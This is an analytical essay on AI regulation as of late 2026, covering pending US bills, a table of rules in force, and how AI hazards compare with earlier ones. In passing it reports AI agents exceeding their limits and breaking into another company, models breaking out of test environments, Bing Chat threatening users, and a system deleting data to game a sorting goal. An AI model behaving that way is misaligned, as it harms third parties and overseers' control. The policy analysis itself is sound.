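Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, Targeted News Service reported on December 3. The bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Usually the government must find a danger before it intervenes, but under this bill, as under European law on medicines, the company would first have to obtain permission.

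The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government-set standards before internal or public use. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors cite the year's events in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, objects that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before release.

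The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address AI that speeds up AI research. It would let officials require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into them. Hashim and colleagues note that this could in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on resources would be fairly easy to enforce, but limiting capability growth would require an agreed way to measure it. METR's struggle to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that nobody has one yet.

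Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. For comparison, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of research tasks in seven months. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress and aim to prevent AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

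### Where each measure stood in early December 2026

Below, a measure counts as substantive if it requires companies to reduce a risk or lets officials block a model, even if most of its text is about paperwork.

| Measure | Main trigger | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and training cost | Substantive rule | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, and incidents | Process rule | In force since January 1, 2026 |
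| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, and incidents | Process rule | Signed in December 2025, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Process and substantive rules | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies' own capability tiers | Voluntary commitment | Open to signature since 2025 |
| China's generative AI measures | Public services that can influence opinion | Process rule | In force since August 15, 2023, with further legislation promised |
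| US executive order of June 2 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary commitment | In effect, with the framework unpublished |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way around safeguards | Substantive order | Imposed June 12, lifted June 30, 2026 |
| White House Accord | Calendar dates | Voluntary commitment | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, spending, and imminent risk | Process rule with substantive emergency powers | Revised bill, not law |
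| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Substantive rule | Introduced December 3, 2026, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Planned internal or public use, and government safety standards | Substantive rule | Discussion draft, not law |

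## Do advanced AI systems meet the tests used for earlier hazards?

Most AI rules now in force require disclosure, and Congress is debating whether to go further. The five questions drawn from earlier hazards help judge whether it should, and the answers differ for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

### Is there a credible mechanism?

Tokson argues that AI could cause human extinction in three steps. Developers build AI that is generally more capable than people, its goals conflict with human interests, and people then die out, as other species have after meeting a more capable rival. He finds a partial precedent for each step. Programs already beat people at chess and Go. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

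Such precedents are too loose for forecasters to estimate each step and multiply the results, as Tokson thinks they can. If a reasonable person could put each of the three steps anywhere between 10 and 90 percent, the product could be anything from 0.1 to 73 percent. But the precedents do make it harder to call any step impossible, which is enough to meet a test of mechanism.

*The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, from Neuroscience News, summarises research that makes the opposing case. The research argues that computer scientists overlook the social, political and physical limits that would stop an AI system from becoming all-powerful, and that AI is a collection of separate applications already covered by existing laws, from copyright to medical regulation. This is a fair objection to stories about a single unstoppable machine, but a weaker answer to concerns about misuse,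 because a model doesn't have to be all-powerful to help someone make a pathogen or disable a hospital's computers.

Vermeer (2024) raises a better objection in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND. Planners could describe in detail how two states would fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons and cause a nuclear winter, but Vermeer found that accounts of AI catastrophe lacked the same detail and rigour. In 2026, agents exceeded their limits and broke into another company, which filled in some of the early steps towards loss of control. There is no comparably good account of the later steps, in which people try to stop such a system and permanently fail. The mechanism is therefore credible for cyberattack and biological misuse, and credible but incomplete for an irreversible loss of control.

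### How strong is the evidence?

Supporters of regulation cite expert opinion as well as tests and incidents. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction, or something equivalent, at 10 percent or more. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The two surveys used different questions, and both have the limits of opinion surveys already described.

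Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They also hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. The court case over EPA's lead rule supports him, since four of the nine judges rejected the agency's view of the danger and the rule still improved public health.

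Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust the probability estimates, but not knowing the probability of a catastrophe doesn't make it low. Their doubt also applies mainly to systems that nobody has built. With existing systems, researchers can measure whether a model helps novices in a laboratory and how often agents break their rules.

### The demand for marginal risk

In 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm compared with those tools.

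The concept helps identify the most effective measure. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 would-be attackers could make a pathogen using the internet alone, and 12 could do so with AI. A perfect rule on AI would stop two of those 12, while a perfect check on the companies that sell DNA would stop them all.

The weakness of marginal risk as a condition for regulating is that the baseline rises with each new model. If each model is 10 percent more dangerous than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times what it was. Casper and colleagues add that any estimate of future marginal risk is partly speculative, so a government that waits to understand it fully may wait indefinitely.

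Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors proposed a milder version, also in 2024. They wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", which presumably means rules that are expensive or hard to undo. They set four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues find these easy to agree with but too vague to use. A legislature could not tell from the milestones when it had enough evidence to act. Casper and colleagues also note that one existing database of AI risks arguably met the first milestone before Bommasani's group proposed it.

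### Is the evidence biased?

Casper and colleagues argue that a government relying only on existing evidence will neglect some dangers, because of how that evidence comes about. They give several reasons:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.
- **Some harms are easier to study.** Researchers can readily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias is harder to find. Many tests meant to measure safety turned out to track a model's general ability instead.
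- **A disaster may have no precedent.** The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth.
- **The industry pays for much of the research.** By one estimate, a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

Challenger's nine successful flights were weak evidence that it was safe, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine in a row about 39 percent of the time. A few years of AI use without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence of safety.

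Casper and colleagues also accuse some of those who ask for more evidence of using the same tactic as companies that cited scientific doubt to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Their paper sets three unlabelled quotations side by side, one from a doctor who testified on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047. It also reports that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 evidence article had business ties that the article did not disclose.

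The similarity between the quotations proves little, because people defending a harmless product would rightly ask for evidence in the same words. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument, but not to reject it. Bias can also lead people to overstate the risk, since some developers profit from describing their models as powerful, and some safety researchers depend on donors who fear catastrophe. The comparison does support getting evidence from people whom the industry does not choose or pay.

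### Would the evidence satisfy American judges?

The Clean Air Act and the Benzene case do not govern AI, but their standards give a rough idea of how much could be proved about each hazard. The main difference is that Justice Stevens, in the Benzene case, required an agency to show that a significant risk probably exists, while Judge Wright, interpreting the Clean Air Act, accepted a lower probability when the harm was graver.

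| Hazard | "May reasonably be anticipated to endanger" (Wright) | "Significant risk" (Stevens) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Probably passes, because a developer has concluded that its own model could meaningfully help make a known weapon | Doubtful, because the laboratory trial found no clear gain for novices |
| Cyberattack | Passes, because agents have broken into a real company | Passes for serious damage, doubtful for a catastrophe |
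| Loss of control | Passes on the UN panel's reading of the 2026 breach, doubtful on its critics' reading | Probably fails for a catastrophe, because nobody can show that people would be unable to regain control |

Wright's rule against "hunches or wild guesses" would exclude some arguments about superintelligence, but not reasoning from tests and recorded incidents. Stevens would let an agency lean towards caution where reputable scientists supported its assumptions, so a determined regulator might have a stronger case than the right-hand column suggests. For example, forecasters thought a large rise in novices' success would increase the yearly chance of a major outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean 400 more expected deaths a year, which most people would call significant. But the agency would still have to show that AI probably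 causes such a rise in novices' success, and so far it could not.

### Would the harm be irreversible, and come too soon?

Deaths are irreversible whatever causes them, but the hazards differ in how long people have to respond. Operators can usually restore a computer network, but nobody can recall a spreading pathogen, or a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Druzin and colleagues think humanity may get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligent system. They contrast AI, which is code that runs on any sufficiently powerful computers, with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials that inspectors can monitor. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) similarly notes that few actors controlled earlier technologies of this kind, while AI spreads quickly among states, companies and others.

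People who favor waiting to regulate AI doubt that the danger is close or that anyone could write useful rules yet. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, wants to postpone rules on existential threats until regulators know more. Edesess (2026) also argues for waiting in *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*. When Anthropic found that its Mythos model could quickly discover flaws in widely used software, it gave the model only to about 50 large technology firms so that they could repair the flaws. Edesess asks how a law could have specified that response in advance. He would let an industry consortium write standards, because it could do so faster than a government, and add regulation later if experience shows a need.

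He is right that detailed rules would have been hard to draft. The Commerce Department's June recall order shows what can go wrong when officials improvise. But Anthropic's restraint was voluntary, and another developer might have released the model. Slow regulation is also a reason not to wait, since a government that needs years to act has to start before the danger is obvious.

Nobody knows how long governments can safely wait. Edesess asks them to monitor developments carefully in the meantime, which they can do only if companies tell them about those developments. His argument is therefore an objection to detailed limits on AI but not to a duty to report.

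*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) raises a separate objection, that stories of an imminent AI takeover distract the public and regulators from the economic and computing power a few companies already hold. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is more moderate. It argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on urgent risks but also need to understand the existential threat. Legislative time is limited, so there is a trade-off, but it is smaller for disclosure rules, which can expose present abuses as well as future dangers.

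### Is there something to measure?

Officials can measure some of what goes into AI much better than what comes out. Vermeer's comparison with nuclear weapons shows why this matters. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired it, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up. Governments could not keep the science secret for long, but they had more success tracking physical things such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

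The products of AI development are digital, and Vermeer cites encryption as an example of how hard such products can be to control. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software, but it couldn't stop the knowledge from spreading, and constitutional protection for free speech made its legal position uncertain. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any AI rule that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

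Training a frontier model still takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, so governments have something physical to count. The policy analyst Adam Thierer doubts that they could use it internationally. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that countries will not give up AI capabilities while their adversaries develop them, and that enforcing a global limit could require mass surveillance. This is a serious objection to a worldwide ban, but a weaker one to a single country's rules for the few companies on its territory that train the largest models.

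AI therefore passes this test for the development of frontier models and mostly fails it for what people do with copies afterwards.

### Is the cost proportionate?

Thierer emphasises the hidden harms of refusing a technology, such as products that never appear, higher prices, slower growth, and lessons people would have learned by trial and error. He adds that blocking AI could create new existential risks by depriving society of tools that reduce existing ones. McGinnis makes the same argument more sharply, saying that the benefits are certain and extraordinary while experts disagree about the risk. These are strong objections to a ban and fairly strong ones to licensing. Even Thierer accepts that a few uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by police, may need precautionary rules.

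Casper and colleagues think the balance is different for process rules. A poor understanding of AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, they argue, though not always a decisive one. For a process rule it is a reason to go ahead, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They propose 15 such measures, none of which requires proof of any particular danger:

- **Public institutions:** a government institute that studies AI risks.
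- **Basic facts:** registration of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally, with records of their intended behaviour and of the computing power that the developer uses.
- **Safety records:** internal risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures and shutdown procedures.
- **Later developments:** monitoring after release, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.
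- **Accountability:** access to these documents for authorities and, with redactions, the public, protection for whistleblowers, and a power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its peers.

By one count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States only one, its AI institute. None of the governments examined had given courts the power to compare records. California has since added some of the measures the United States lacked, including incident reports.

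The emphasis on written records has a legal reason. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because plaintiffs can obtain the documents and use them in court. A company that investigates carefully may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't look. Requiring every company to keep the same records removes the advantage of not looking, and comparing the records would expose a developer that did less than its competitors.

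### What would process rules cost?

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. The first is that it would burden developers. They reply that process rules are much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the leading companies have already promised to do many of the things on the list. The second is that it would lead to stricter rules. They reply that information does this only if it persuades lawmakers, and that a democracy should not avoid learning about what it consumes.

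The second answer is convincing. The first is less so because it is about the largest companies, and an independent assessment costs a small developer proportionally more. Publishing security details might also help thieves, and extensive documentation could reassure people without making anything safer. The June recall also gave companies a reason not to look for weaknesses they would have to report.

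The downside of registration should be weighed against the part of the danger that registration would remove, and a registry that nobody reads removes none. Casper and colleagues instead compare the downside with the large-scale risks of AI and call it "practically negligible". The rules are still probably worthwhile if an agency has the staff to use the information, but the case for them depends on that condition more than Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

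The two camps now disagree less than they seem to. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan and the three leaders of California's expert group, asked governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to block action, and this time they disclosed a list of industry positions. They also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response.

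They still put more weight on marginal risk than Casper and colleagues do. They are also more critical of thresholds based on computing power, which Casper and colleagues defend as a stopgap until agencies can test models well. Neither group claims that the present evidence justifies every substantive rule. In 2024, Casado was more reluctant to regulate than either group and wanted the marginal risk understood before governments departed from existing law at all. Thierer and Edesess prefer informal standards or light oversight.

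### Does maximin or human rights law require action?

Some scholars argue that governments should go further even without better evidence. Tokson applies maximin, or planning for the worst case, when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can work out the odds. He concludes that meaningful regulation of AI is better than waiting.

Tokson's maximin argument would justify stricter measures than he wants. He described SB 1047, with its basic safety requirements, as a small step in the right direction. But a small step leaves much of the worst case in place, and strict maximin would favour whatever measure removed it, perhaps a complete ban. He also grants that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harm it prevents, though weighing benefits against harms is no longer maximin. And if AI might help prevent a pandemic, as Thierer's point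 about lost tools implies, the cautious option also has a terrible worst case. None of these objections affects Tokson's more modest claim that uncertainty does not by itself rule out regulation.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to act on AI. Human rights treaties protect the right to life, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the main treaties, has said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if no one ends up dying. In a case against Australia, the committee considered danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to supervise dangerous activities such as waste sites near homes. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but states must protect people from what companies do. Druzin and colleagues combine these rulings with the precautionary principle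 and conclude that disagreement among scientists does not excuse inaction.

Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities that count against their argument. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether officials knew of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The rulings that favour Druzin and colleagues mostly concern familiar dangers, such as floods and pollution, whose existence nobody doubted. A court might well refuse to extend those rulings as far as human extinction by AI.

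The narrower claims are better supported. A duty to investigate a serious warning and to supervise the companies concerned would follow fairly naturally from the existing cases. Trade law would also give a government some room to restrict AI, because the WTO's Appellate Body has allowed states to rely in good faith on a minority of qualified scientists when protecting health.

### Can insurers put a price on an AI disaster?

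Another proposal, in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), is meant to supply some of the missing numbers by having the US government copy an exercise it runs for terrorism. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme that shares extreme terrorism losses between insurers and the Treasury. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the programme to calculate what it would cost them. At least 90 percent respond.

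In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

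Carpenter and colleagues want officials to write similar scenarios for AI. The estimates would indicate where the country is most exposed, and planning for the scenarios might suggest safeguards it could adopt at once. They concede that an AI disaster could be global or set off a chain of other disasters, which would make it much harder to model than a bomb in one city.

The exercise estimates how large a loss would be, but not how likely it is. Regulators can still use the estimate to work out how likely a disaster must be to justify a rule. For example, a $1.2 billion rule that would halve the loss from a $240 billion disaster is worthwhile on average if the chance of the disaster exceeds 1 percent. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriters to play down the least plausible catastrophes, which seems doubtful because the government chooses the scenario and asks the insurers only for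 its cost.

Selling insurance is harder because insurers must estimate the probability of a loss to set a price. EconoFact says that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and cites a report that OpenAI could not buy as much coverage in 2025 as it might need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

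Two other schemes are meant to work around this. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers above a certain size according to the risk they create. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Developers with worse safety scores would pay those buyers more. Both schemes would reward caution only if somebody could score developers' safety accurately, a problem evaluators already face. Trout also concedes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe.

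Both chambers of Congress had passed seven-year extensions of the original programme by late September but had not agreed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

### How good are the historical comparisons?

People on both sides support their views with past cases, and each case resembles AI in some respects only.

| Case | What it shares with AI | What is different |
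|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Governments acted before scientists had proved global damage, and a few large companies dominated production | CFCs were measurable chemicals with substitutes in sight, and nobody expected them to transform the economy |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers raised the alarm about their own work, before any known harm | A small group largely agreed on the risks and could test them safely |
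| Particle colliders | The worst fears came from theory, and many reviewers had a stake in the result | Physicists had well-tested theories and a natural experiment in cosmic rays |
| Nuclear technology | It has military and civilian uses, and the most advanced work needs enormous resources | Governments led development, inspectors could track materials, and everyone had seen Hiroshima |

The ozone case is good evidence that governments can agree on a treaty before a hazard is proven. It gives little reason to expect an AI treaty to be as easy to reach, because governments asked companies to replace a chemical, while stopping a frontier model may mean giving up abilities that nothing else provides.

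AI in 2026 looks more like the dispute over editing the genes of human embryos than the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing, which supporters of a pause on AI often cite. Vermeer contrasts the two cases and attributes the moratorium's success partly to the small number of researchers involved and the narrow, technical scope of their discussion. Scientists called for restraint in editing embryos in 2015, but three years later a researcher in China announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. China had rules against it, and he went to prison. When scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium, many leading colleagues objected. By that time the field involved far more money, more countries and harder ethical questions than in 1974.

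GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* draws on biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. It concludes that a danger's severity may not be enough to make people act, and that success often depends on support from those who stand to lose from action. DuPont's change of position on CFCs fits this, as does the fossil fuel industry's long resistance to climate policy. The asteroid case is more encouraging, because astronomers persuaded governments to take seriously a danger many people had laughed at.

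These comparisons cannot be used to predict what will happen with AI, because there are so few cases and commentators can choose which ones to cite. They are more useful for identifying what made a rule workable, such as a material that inspectors could count.

### Do warning events lead to agreements?

Many people in AI policy expect governments to cooperate only after a frightening incident. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, tested this idea against nuclear accidents, ozone depletion and epidemics. It found that an alarming event was more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions were already in place: a capable institution, a clear cause, cross-border harm, aligned political interests and a ready solution.

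The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed American regulation but led to no treaty, because the damage stayed within the US and the country could fix the failures itself. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, governments adopted two binding conventions within five months, on early notification and on assistance. They could act that quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and both sides in the Cold War trusted it. The Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

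Epidemics fit the pattern less well. SARS led to stronger health regulations in 2005, but the Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to no new binding agreement. Covid-19 led to a pandemic treaty, but the treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Having an experienced institution was not enough when governments distrusted one another and disputed the cause of the pandemic.

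The study covers a handful of cases that its author chose, and it acknowledges that the five conditions overlap. It also describes CFC substitutes as ready before the Montreal Protocol, although the most important ones were not. The conditions are best read as a list of obstacles.

By that list, AI is poorly prepared. Investigators may struggle to decide whether a failure came from the model, its operator or an attacker, and no AI body combines the technical knowledge and diplomatic standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986. The events of 2026 have so far followed the course of Three Mile Island. Rozen (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings* that US lawmakers called for new rules within days of Christiano's warning in September. Voluntary pledges and more bills have followed, but no treaty has.

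Three Mile Island had one lasting effect abroad. The American nuclear industry responded by creating an institute that inspected every plant and compared the plants' performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used the institute as the model for an international association.
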